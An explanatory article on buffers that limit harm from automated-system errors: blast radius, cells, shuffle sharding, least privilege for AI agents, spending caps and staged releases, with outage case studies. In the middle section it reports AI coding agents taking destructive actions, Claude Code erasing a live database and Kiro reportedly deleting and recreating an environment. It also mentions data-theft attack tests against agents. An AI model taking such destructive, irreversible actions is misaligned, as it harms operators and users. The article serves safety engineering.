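# Blast-radius limits, sandboxing, rollback and other buffers between an automated system's errors and harm

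## How a fault becomes harm, and where a buffer acts

In the engineering of automated systems, a buffer is a property of a system or its surroundings that reduces the harm from an error without making the error less likely. Examples include a daily limit on cash withdrawals, the undo command in a word processor, and a hospital's spare generator. Buffers matter because every check lets some errors through, and because automated systems act quickly and in volume. These systems range from pipelines that install new software on servers to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take actions such as editing files or sending payments.

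### From fault to harm

The vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the field that studies when people can justifiably trust a system's service. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978), in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*, distinguished fault, error and failure, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, built these terms into a general taxonomy. A fault is a defect or wrong input that can cause a system to go wrong. An error is a wrong internal state or output that a fault produces. A failure occurs when the system's service, as seen from outside, departs from what it should do. Harm is the resulting loss to people, property or data.

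Hanmer (2006) gives an example in *Error Containment*. A programmer misplaces a decimal point in a constant, the number of motor steps that turn a robot's arm by one degree. The wrong constant is the fault, and it can sit in the code for months. When the program uses the constant, it computes a step count ten times too large, which is the error. The arm then rotates wrongly, which is the failure. Whether this causes harm depends on who or what is within reach of the arm.

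The chain can break at any link. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, and as Avižienis and colleagues point out, many errors never reach the outside, because the program overwrites the wrong value before anything uses it or a redundant part supplies the right one. The chain also repeats. When component A passes a wrong result to component B, A's failure is a fault for B, and B now contains an error. The term "failure" is therefore clear only when the failing system is specified. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 standard, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) summarises it, also uses "error" for human mistakes and defines a fault as the manifestation of an error, which nearly reverses the order.

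A fault and the errors it causes need separate repairs. In a database, Randell and colleagues note, replacing the bad program repairs the fault, but the wrong records stay wrong until someone corrects them. Most systems need the corrected records to carry on, and can often run for a while with the bad program still in place. Neither repair reverses what has already happened outside the system. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform for self-improving AI agents where engineers could undo all four types of change to an agent by switching back to the old version, but in no case did this reverse what the change had already done to users.

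### Preventing, catching and buffering

Prevention makes faults rarer through better tools, training and testing. Catching stops an error before commit, the moment an action takes effect outside the system that chose it. For example, a clerk who approves each payment can catch a wrong one before it goes out. Buffering limits the effects of an uncaught error.

Safety engineers use all three together. For aircraft computers, Torres-Pomales (2015), in *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems*, sets out three layers of defence that match them fairly closely: fewer and more independent faults, local containment of errors, and an architecture that makes the remaining errors less severe. The layers are combined because no single one contains everything. Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, instead distinguish robustness, the ability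 to withstand a shock, from resilience, which is assessed by assuming the shock has already done damage and measuring how fast the system recovers. Buffers can provide either, since a cap on losses is a form of robustness and a way to undo them is a form of resilience.

How closely a system must be checked for errors depends on its buffers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states that the harder an action's effects are to repair, the more evidence and independent review the action should get before it runs. A company might let an agent draft a thousand emails unsupervised but still want a person to review any email before the agent sends it.

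In April 2024 Citigroup meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion. Two employees missed the error, including one whose job was to check the transaction before processing. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after posting. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no funds left the bank, according to two Fortune (2025) reports. Citi said in a statement carried by The Independent that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed". If that is right, the bank had two buffers against a loss after the first checks failed. It could reverse the entry, and the sum was too large to pay out. The limit on size would presumably not have stopped the bank from paying out a mistaken credit of $81,000.

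Most buffers are one of five kinds. A bounded blast radius limits the people, records, machines or money that one error can affect before something stops it. For agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes it as nested limits, from an isolated process out to a spending cap. Reversibility is the extent to which people can undo an action or make up for it afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes this from whether the agent had permission to act. Redundancy is a second component or copy that can deliver the right result when the first goes wrong. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an action can run without affecting the real one. A low error propagation gain means that one error produces, on average, few or small errors at the next step.

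### Ten thousand refunds a day

Take an online retailer whose AI agent issues 10,000 refunds a day. It gets 0.1% of them wrong, which makes 10. Checks before payment catch half, so 5 wrong refunds go out. Each costs $200 on average, $1,000 in all, and the retailer manages to recover 80% of that. The expected loss is what remains, $200 a day. As a formula:

expected daily loss = N × p × (1 − c) × s × (1 − r)

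= 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $200 × 0.2 = $200

N is the number of refunds, p is the share that are wrong, c is the share of wrong refunds that the retailer stops before commit, s is the mean loss per wrong refund that goes out, and r is the share of that loss the retailer recovers. Prevention lowers p, and ordinary checks raise c. The table uses invented but plausible figures and changes one thing at a time.

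| Buffer | What it changes | Example | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded blast radius | s, the mean loss | A ceiling on the size of a refund brings s down to $120 | $120 |
| Reversibility | r, the recoverable share | A one-day hold on payouts raises r to 90% | $100 |
| Redundancy | 1 − c, the share that goes out | A second, separately built calculation blocks 3 of the 5 | $80 |
| Sandbox | 1 − c, the share that goes out | A trial run on a copy of the accounts exposes 1 of the 5 | $160 |
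| Low propagation gain | A multiplier on the whole sum, so far 1 | Without it, each wrong refund causes one more of the same cost | $400 |

Redundancy and sandboxing change the same factor as an ordinary check, but they work differently. A check judges a proposed refund. With the other two, the error still happens, but a sandbox confines the wrong refund to a place where it does no harm, and redundancy supplies the right figure from another calculation. The border between catching an error and buffering it is blurry here, but the distinction matters little.

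Because the factors multiply, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. GuardedAct, a design for agents that repair failing servers, uses this trade-off to decide which actions need human review. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), each proposed action gets the score 1 − (B/Bmax) × (1 − r), where B is its blast radius in simulation, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions, and r is its reversibility from 0 to 1. The score covers only the buffers and has no term for how likely the action is to be wrong. Actions that score under 0.6 go to a person. Rolling back a configuration has an r of 0.90, so it passes whatever its blast radius. Restarting a server has an r of 0.10, so it passes only if its blast radius is under about 44% of the maximum. The r values are based on only 30 hand-labelled cases.

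### Scattered and systematic errors

The $200 figure assumes that the errors are scattered, meaning separate slips with separate causes. If they are, the average is a good guide. If the slips are independent and cost the same, the number of wrong refunds that go out each day will vary around 5, and a day with more than 15, costing over $600, should come about once in forty years.

Suppose an update points the agent to the wrong price list, and every refund is wrong, by $200 on average. This is a systematic error, one fault repeated in every output. The gross loss is 10,000 × $200, or $2 million a day, and the other factors in the formula also become unreliable. Faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which Avižienis and colleagues define as errors that the detection mechanisms cannot tell apart. A check that passes one of these refunds will therefore tend to pass them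 all, so c is likely to be near 0 or 1 rather than a half. The 80% recovery rate came from staff who chased 5 customers a day. The loss is $400,000 if they can do as well with 10,000, but they may not be able to.

The average loss barely reflects this difference. Suppose a $2 million loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day. Its expected cost is $200 a day, the same as for the scattered errors. A retailer with scattered errors loses a few hundred dollars most days and can budget for it, but one with only the systematic risk loses nothing for 27 years, on average, and then loses $2 million at once, which could put it out of business.

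Nobody could get the 1 in 10,000 figure from experience, either. After 1,000 days without such an event, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a chance of about 0.3% a day, which would put the expected loss at $6,000 a day rather than $200. Torres-Pomales treats uncertainty as a component of risk alongside likelihood and severity, and wants more confidence in the estimates when the possible failures are worse. But for systematic errors, there is plenty of data on minor slips and almost none on ruinous ones.

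This is why engineers try hard to keep failures scattered. The aim in Torres-Pomales is for component failures to happen one at a time, with enough time between them to recover from each. A systematic error breaks that condition immediately. A limit on the number of refunds, nearly useless against five separate mistakes, starts to help against a systematic error, but the shared cause may also disable several protections together.

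### Detection delay

The loss from a systematic error depends mostly on how long the error runs. Detection delay is the time between an error taking effect and someone or something noticing it. At 10,000 refunds a day, the agent issues about 417 an hour, so if all of them are wrong, the retailer loses some $83,000 an hour before any recovery. If detection takes 90 minutes, as it did at Citigroup, the loss is $125,000. If the error starts in the evening and nobody checks for twelve hours, the loss is $1 million. Delay also lowers r, because customers spend the money or close their accounts.

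Most buffers slow or delay harm, which helps only if someone notices the error in time. Cutting the agent's limit from 10,000 refunds a day to 1,000 reduces the cost of a systematic error from $2 million a day to $200,000, but the loss still reaches $2 million if nobody notices for ten days. A hold on payouts helps only if someone checks them before the hold ends. Avižienis and colleagues state that rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, starts only after something has detected an error. Redundancy can correct an error with nobody watching, because a majority vote among three copies can outvote a wrong one. But Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking errors this way can hide a gradual loss of the spare copies until one more fault is fatal, so practical designs generally add detection.

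A failure has to be detected and handled before the user or environment reaches an unsafe state. Torres-Pomales calls the interval between the failure and that state "time-to-criticality", and its length depends on the surroundings. For a car with electronic steering, one design requirement allows an outage of at most 50 milliseconds, which is too short for any human response. A refund system has hours or perhaps days, so a person with a dashboard may be enough.

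Early evidence on whether AI agents notice their faults is discouraging. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the runs from their main collection, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 runs. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Agents typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the same loop recurred in another form.

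These figures come from an AI model's annotations, which were not checked for agreement with human annotators. Runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and fixed it are mostly missing from a sample of failures, so the true rate of useful detection must be higher. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study cannot show how much harm the delays would have caused. It still gives a reason to doubt that an agent will notice its own wrong refunds.

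## Blast radius: how much one error can touch

Engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives to describe everything an error could affect before something stops it, even if the actual damage is smaller. If a faulty clean-up script has permission to delete 400 databases and an engineer happens to halt it after 3, the blast radius is still 400. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an AI agent's blast radius as everything one mistake can affect before the system requires new authorisation. By that definition, a compulsory stop reduces the blast radius, unlike an engineer's chance intervention.

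Blast radius is separate from severity, which is how badly the error harms each person or thing it reaches, and from likelihood, which is how often the error happens. A misspelt street name on every invoice a company sends has a wide blast radius and almost no severity. A tenfold overdose for one patient has a blast radius of one and may be fatal. Roughly, the expected harm is the product of the three:

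expected harm = likelihood × number affected × mean harm to each

The factors in the retailer's risk of a wrong price list multiply to $200 a day, and halving any one of them halves that figure. But if the retailer halves the likelihood, it still faces a $2 million day, half as often. If it halves the number of refunds that one bad price list can reach, its worst day costs $1 million. Reach is also easier to determine than the likelihood of a rare error, because an engineer can often work it out from the design by listing what a credential gives access to.

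### Explosives and ships

Britain regulated where people could store explosives as early as 1719, according to Hopler (2007), in *The American Table of Distances*. An explosion in 1864 that caused destruction and deaths as far as ten miles away led to the Explosives Act of 1875. In the United States, explosives travelled mostly by rail, so the stores stood close to passenger trains. In 1909 the manufacturers set up a committee to work out safe distances. The committee collected data on almost fifty years of explosions, some involving about a million pounds of material, according to the Institute of Makers of Explosives (2017), the industry's trade body. Its table, adopted in 1910, gave a minimum distance from houses and railways for each quantity stored. The committee counted substantial structural damage to buildings but not broken windows or fallen plaster, so even for explosives the radius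 depends on how much harm counts.

The current version is a federal regulation, ATF's *§ 555.218 Table of distances for storage of explosive materials*. A magazine, or store, that holds 10,000 pounds of explosives behind a barricade must be at least 865 feet from the nearest inhabited building. The same distance applies to each of two such magazines if they are at least 78 feet apart. Because an explosion in one could set off the other, two magazines closer together than that count as a single 20,000-pound magazine, and the required distance from the building rises to 975 feet.

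Barricades are also limited, because a barrier contains only the kinds of spread it blocks. An earth mound stops flying debris, but the Institute of Makers of Explosives notes that it has little effect on the air blast beyond a few tens of feet.

Ships contain damage with walls instead of distance. Watertight bulkheads divide the hull into compartments, so a hole floods one compartment and the rest keep the ship afloat. The *Titanic* could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg in April 1912 opened more than four. The compartments had no watertight tops, and the bulkheads ended only a few metres above the normal waterline. As the weight of the water pulled the bow down, water poured over one bulkhead into the next compartment, which pulled the bow lower and brought the top of the next bulkhead down to the water.

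Water could spread without breaking any of those walls. The plans showed them as separate barriers, but each one protected the ship only while the hull floated near its normal level, and every flooded compartment changed that level. Groups of servers can fail in a similar way. When one machine fails, the others take over its work, and the extra load, or the same bad request, can bring them down in turn.

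### Cells

Cloud engineers build compartments by running many small copies of a service instead of one large one. Amazon Web Services' *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022), which borrows the term "bulkhead" from ships, calls each copy a cell. A cell is a complete, independent instance of the service with a fixed maximum size. Some attribute of each request, such as the customer's account number, determines which cell handles it. When the service grows, the operator adds cells rather than enlarging existing ones.

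Fixing the size of each cell limits how many customers its failure can affect. Suppose a service has a million customers in 20 cells of 50,000. One failed cell affects 50,000 customers, or 5% of the total. If the service doubles to 40 cells, a failed cell still affects 50,000 customers, which is now 2.5% of the total. Without cells, the number that one failure could affect would have doubled.

Whole regions can serve as cells. *Deployment Archetypes for Cloud Applications* (2021) describes applications that keep each user's data in a single region and run a separate copy of the software in each region. A faulty change in one region then affects only the users whose data is stored there. This works only if the data divides cleanly between cells. An app where any user can message any other needs traffic between cells, which AWS warns creates dependencies between them and reduces the benefit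 of separating them.

### Shuffle sharding

Cells limit how many customers a failure affects, but it still affects everyone in the cell where it occurs. Amazon found an inexpensive way to reduce that number further when it built Route 53, a service that translates domain names into network addresses. Attackers often try to knock a domain offline by flooding its servers with requests. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method using an example with eight servers, or workers.

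If all eight of a service's workers serve every customer, an attack on one customer overwhelms one worker, then the next as the others take over its load, and can bring down the whole service. If the operator splits the workers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to a pair, the attack stops at two workers, and the 25% of customers assigned to that pair lose service. Fixed pairs require more spare capacity. When one of eight shared workers fails, the other seven can share its load, so each can normally run at up to 87.5% of capacity. In a fixed pair, the partner has to absorb the whole load, so each worker can normally run at only 50%.

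With shuffle sharding, the operator assigns each customer to any two of the eight workers. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. Suppose the attack on one customer disables workers 1 and 4, and the customers are spread evenly over the 28 pairs. The other customers then fall into these groups:

| Their pair of workers | Number of pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 and 4 | 1 | 3.6% | They lose both workers and all service |
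| Either 1 or 4, plus a healthy worker | 12 | 42.9% | They lose one worker |
| Neither 1 nor 4 | 15 | 53.6% | No effect |

AWS gives the scope of impact as 1/28, seven times better than 25%. That figure holds only if customers on the 12 pairs in the middle row keep their service, which they do if their software detects a failed request and tries the other worker. AWS states this condition, saying that clients must be able to work around the fault, "with retries for example".

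Without retries the advantage disappears. If the software sends each request to one of its two workers at random and gives up when it fails, the 12 pairs with one failed worker lose half their requests, and the one pair with two failed workers loses all of them. The share of requests that fail is (1 + 12 × ½) / 28 = 25%, the same as with fixed pairs, because two of the eight workers are down in both cases. But these failures affect 13 of the 28 pairs, so 46% of customers notice them instead of 25%.

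Retries also shift load onto the six healthy workers. Together they have to carry the traffic of 27 pairs, so each handles about 29% more than normal. If they lack that much spare capacity, they can fail too, and the bound no longer holds.

The number of possible server combinations grows quickly with the number of servers. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can give every domain its own combination and ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. If an attack takes down all four servers of one domain, every other domain still has at least two. AWS can then move the targeted domain to capacity it reserves for attacks. The alternative at the time was to protect every domain with specialised filtering equipment, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

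### Limits on authority

An AI agent's equivalent of a bulkhead is a limit on its authority. The oldest such limit is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions the current task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for assigning permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can work out a new set of permissions for each one. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable or evasive it is.

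Ordinary practice is much looser. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that logs in with a common type of access token and gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the user can open. If the task is to fix one bug in one repository, all the others are needlessly within the blast radius. Asking the user to approve each action may not help much, since one vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but a person who approves requests that often is unlikely to read each one closely.

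Jarmak recommends that agents have read-only access by default. When an agent needs to change something, it should receive short-lived permission for one named action on one target. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the logs and settings but not change them. If it proposed restoring the previous version, a person or a separate policy system would authorise that single operation, and the credential would expire after the call. Instructing an agent not to delete anything does not reduce the blast radius, because its credentials still allow deletion.

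Narrow permissions can leave agents making decisions from partial information, as happened at one organisation Jarmak cites. This is a reason to set read and write permissions separately, but broad read access increases what an agent can leak. The direct evidence for this advice is two accounts from practitioners, which show how such failures happen but not how often.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a more public example. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish live systems from duplicates it was meant to clean up, and it erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. A credential that could delete only the duplicates would have made the same error harmless. Grigorev eventually recovered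 the data with help from AWS support.

Permissions determine what an agent can touch. Within those permissions, a spending cap limits how much money it can spend, a rate limit restricts how many actions it can take in a given time, and an expiring credential limits how long it has access.

These limits become harder to enforce when an agent hands work to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a budget that passes down the chain. Each resource gets a blast-radius score between 0 and 1, and each action uses up part of a fixed total. If the total is 1 and the first agent has used 0.6, a sub-agent can touch only resources that score 0.4 or less. The sub-agent inherits its parent's spent budget and permissions, and it can never widen either. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources therefore cannot grow at any step. The proof covers a single chain. Two sub-agents working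 in parallel must draw on one shared budget, or each could spend the remaining 0.4.

### A cap of 500 refunds

Suppose the retailer lets its agent issue 500 refunds and then pauses it until an employee releases the next batch. At 417 refunds an hour, the agent reaches the cap after 72 minutes. If every refund is wrong, by $200 on average, the loss is 500 × $200 = $100,000, compared with $2 million for a full day. If the retailer then recovers 80% of the $100,000, the final loss is $20,000.

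However, $100,000 is the worst case only if the refunds are of average size. If the agent can issue refunds of up to $1,000, the worst case is $500,000. If there is no ceiling on a single refund, a cap on the number of refunds doesn't limit the total paid out. Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit, for example, was one transaction. A cap on the total paid out between pauses avoids this problem.

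The table compares several limits in the case where every refund is wrong by $200 and nobody notices for twelve hours.

| Limit | Setting | Loss before recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $1 million |
| Rate limit | 1,000 refunds an hour | $1 million |
| Expiring credential | Valid for one hour, no automatic renewal | $83,000 |
| Cap on number | 500 refunds, then a pause | $100,000 |
| Cap on money | $100,000 paid out, then a pause | At most $100,000, whatever the size of each refund |

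The rate limit does nothing here because it has to be higher than normal traffic, and the agent is issuing wrong refunds at the normal pace. It would help against a fault such as a loop that issues 1,000 refunds a minute, which in an hour would cost $12 million without the limit and $200,000 with it.

The cap of 500 saves more the longer the retailer would otherwise take to find the error. With a detection delay of 90 minutes, the loss without a cap is $125,000, so the cap saves only $25,000. It is most useful overnight. The cap also causes 20 pauses on a normal day, and its value depends on whether the employee who ends each pause notices the error. If the employee notices it at one pause in ten, the error runs through ten batches on average and costs $1 million.

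### The Kiro outage

The authority given to an AI agent reportedly led to an AWS outage in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage that followed lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

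Amazon disputed the story, saying that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event was brief and affected one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to Engadget, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon employees told the Financial Times that there had been a second incident, which The Decoder reports involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

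The two accounts of the December outage can be reconciled. The Financial Times' sources described why the error happened, while Amazon described why it could do damage. Amazon's public reply does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same excessive permissions could have done the same thing, but that does not show that a person would have been as likely to do it, and neither side has published figures on that. The damage was contained to one service and one region, but the limit on permissions, which should have prevented the deletion, failed.

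A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered reports of a mandatory meeting about incidents with a "high blast radius". Nolan reports that internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice from an outdated internal wiki. It again pointed to the error's reach, saying that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

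### When the bound is false

Some errors stay within every limit and still add up to a large loss. Suppose the retailer's agent overpays each refund by $2. No single refund looks wrong, the number of refunds is normal, and the employee who checks each batch of 500 sees nothing unusual. The loss is $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. Only a check on the total over a long period, such as a monthly comparison of refunds with sales, would reveal the error.

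Permitted actions can also combine into something that nobody meant to permit. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email outside the company can leak the files without breaking either rule. Muruaga's system records the types of action an agent has taken and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. In a test on 544 data-theft cases, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. When Muruaga removed a single pair from its list of forbidden combinations, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The method therefore depends on someone identifying every dangerous combination in advance. It also does little to stop actions that are harmful on their own. In 510 cases of such direct harm, 60.4% of the attacks still succeeded. The record covers only one session, so an agent can still leak a file by reading it in one session and sending it in another. The retailer's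 cap has the same weakness if its count resets whenever the agent restarts.

A fault in a system that controls all the compartments can affect them all at once. Cells need something to direct each request to the right one, and AWS warns that a complicated mapping service just moves the problem into that service. Systems that distribute settings, passwords or software to every cell carry the same risk. In Google's 2025 outage, one faulty policy change reached every region. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, and Engadget reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

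Unlisted dependencies are harder to deal with. Jarmak points out that an agent with no right to delete backups might still be able to delete them by taking on an administrator's role, finding a stored password, or asking a less restricted service to do it. To find the real blast radius, an engineer has to follow each of these routes to its end or estimate the result by simulation. Other agents are routes too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access. The paper treats every channel between two agents as two-way, because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through the results it returns.

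*Airlock* (2026) shows such a route in a small system of agents that control household devices. A planning agent wrote a schedule with one corrupted entry, and an assistant agent read it. Because the entry stayed in shared memory, it affected everything the assistant did afterwards. The damage was still growing when an alert arrived, and if nobody acted, another 13 wrong commands reached the lamps in each run. The two obvious remedies were too broad. Stopping the whole team of agents protected the lamps but shut down the assistant, and blocking all device commands also disabled a separate agent that had never read the schedule. An operator who does not know how an error spreads may have to choose between letting it run and switching off healthy parts of the system.

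Finally, isolating cells from one another does not protect against a defect they all share. Suppose a service has 20 cells, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all 20 fail in the same year is 0.01 to the power of 20, which is effectively zero. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software they all run contains a bug that takes every cell down on the same date, the chance of a total outage is 1 in 1,000, and adding more cells does not reduce it. Shuffle sharding has the same limit. It protects customers from problems caused by another customer's traffic, but not from faulty code that all the workers run.

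Caps can fail this way too. If the retailer replaces its one agent with 20, each capped at 500 refunds, and all 20 read the same wrong price list, they can issue 10,000 wrong refunds before the last one pauses. The worst case is then $2 million again, even though the cap on each agent is as strict as before.

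## Staged release: exposing a few before the rest

When every cell runs the same software, a defect in a new version normally reaches all of them at once. In a staged release, the operator applies a change to a small share of machines or users first and extends it to more only if no problems appear. A defect then has a small blast radius at first, and the operator has a chance to stop it before it reaches the rest.

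### From one machine to everyone

Engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. It can be a single server or the company's own staff. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, sends each new version of its software to employees first, then to a rising percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team must define in advance which measurements show that a release has succeeded or failed, how fast the release should spread, and what to do if it fails. Software then carries out the plan, checking the measurements at every step and restoring the old version if they are bad, without waiting for a person.

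A staged release also includes a wait between steps, often called bake time, because some defects take a while to show. Cloudflare's teams can choose longer waits or stricter limits on errors, though strict limits will sometimes stop a healthy release. Old and new versions run side by side during the release, so each must be able to read data the other writes.

Suppose the retailer's next update to its refund agent contains the wrong price list. If the retailer sends 1% of refunds to the new version, it issues about 4 an hour. If every one is wrong by $200 and nobody notices for twelve hours, the loss is $10,000 instead of $1 million. The cap of 500 refunds would have allowed a loss of $100,000 over the same night, and it also caused 20 pauses on every normal day. Staging causes no disruption on days without a release. But it protects only against faults that arrive in a change the retailer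 stages. If someone edits the price list without updating the agent, all 10,000 refunds a day are exposed immediately.

### How many requests reveal a defect

If a defect breaks a share p of requests, each request has a chance of 1 − p of going through normally. The chance that n independent requests all go through is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails and reveals the defect is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

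If a defect breaks 1 request in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of seeing it within 1,000 requests and a 95% chance within 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p requests, where p is the fraction of requests the defect breaks. A defect that breaks one request in a million therefore takes about 3 million requests to detect with 95% probability, while one that breaks every request shows up on the first.

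The table applies this to the retailer, assuming it spends one day at each stage before releasing the new version to everyone. The last three columns give the chance that the defect has caused at least one visible failure by the end of each stage.

| Share of refunds | Refunds on the new version so far | Defect breaks 1 in 100 | Defect breaks 1 in 1,000 | Defect breaks 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
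| 1% | 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 1,100 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 6,100 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 46% |

So the 1-in-10,000 defect is more likely than not to reach full release undetected. This is often tolerable, because the defect then causes an error in only one refund a day. It is a serious gap if the rare failure is also severe, such as a refund with six extra zeros.

Large services can test a release on a small share of traffic much faster than small ones. At 1% of its refunds, the retailer needs 30 days to collect 3,000 of them. A service with a million requests a minute collects 3,000 from 1% of its traffic in 18 seconds. A small operator like the retailer can start with a larger share, say 10%, and collect 3,000 in three days, but a bad release then hurts ten times as many customers per day.

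The formula also assumes that a single failure is enough to indicate a defect, but most services have some failures all the time. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 already fails, and the defect breaks another 1 in 1,000. In 3,000 requests, a healthy version should produce about 3 failures and a defective one about 6. If the operator halts the release at 7 or more failures, it will halt about 3% of healthy releases but only 39% of defective ones. To catch 95% of defective releases while halting no more than 5% of healthy ones, the operator needs roughly 16,000 requests, five times as many as the simple formula suggests.

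Neither more requests nor a longer wait helps if p is zero in the canary, as when a defect is triggered only by a setting that no canary machine has. Delayed errors require a longer wait rather than more traffic. A program that slowly uses up memory and crashes on its third day will handle any number of requests in its first hour without failing.

The number of requests needed to find a silent error depends on p × v, where v is the share of failures that the health checks register. If the checks register 1 failure in 100, the 1-in-1,000 defect takes about 300,000 requests to find instead of 3,000. If they register none, they never find it. The agent that overpays every refund by $2 would pass through all the retailer's stages if the health check only tests whether the payment went through.

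### Staged code, unstaged data

Google, Cloudflare and the security company CrowdStrike all had working systems for staged release before their best-known recent outages. Each company staged some changes but sent the one that triggered the outage everywhere at once.

| Outage | Released in stages | Sent everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The security software | New detection rules for it |
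| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Code for checking customers' quotas | A policy record with blank fields |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A change to database permissions | A data file built from that database |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A larger buffer for inspecting requests | A switch that turned off a test tool |

The items in the last column are data or settings rather than programs, and companies tend to assume they are safe to change quickly. But a program's data determines which parts of its code run, so new data can trigger a defect that has been there for months.

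#### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added code for new quota checks and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because the faulty part of the code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet, so p for that part was zero in every region.

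Two weeks later, someone inserted a policy change that contained blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the change to every region within seconds. Each region's copy of Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, because it had no code to handle them. It restarted, read the same fields and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The new code came with a "red button" that could turn off the faulty part, and Google had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The region us-central-1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Google had to limit how many copies could start at a time, which amounts to staging the recovery.

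The outage also made the problem harder to detect outside Google. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud.

Google said that a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the defect in staging. This is true only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while the flag was still limited to a few projects. If Google had finished turning the feature on in early June and the bad policy had arrived on the 12th, the result would have been the same. Google also promised a change that addresses this problem more directly. It will copy global data to regions gradually, with time to check it, regardless of the business need for instant consistency.

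#### Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model depends on a file of features, the traits it uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare used a database query to rebuild this file every five minutes, then sent it to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on 18 November its engineers were gradually changing permissions on the database. When the query ran on a part they had updated, it returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 features. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file, and websites across the network showed error pages.

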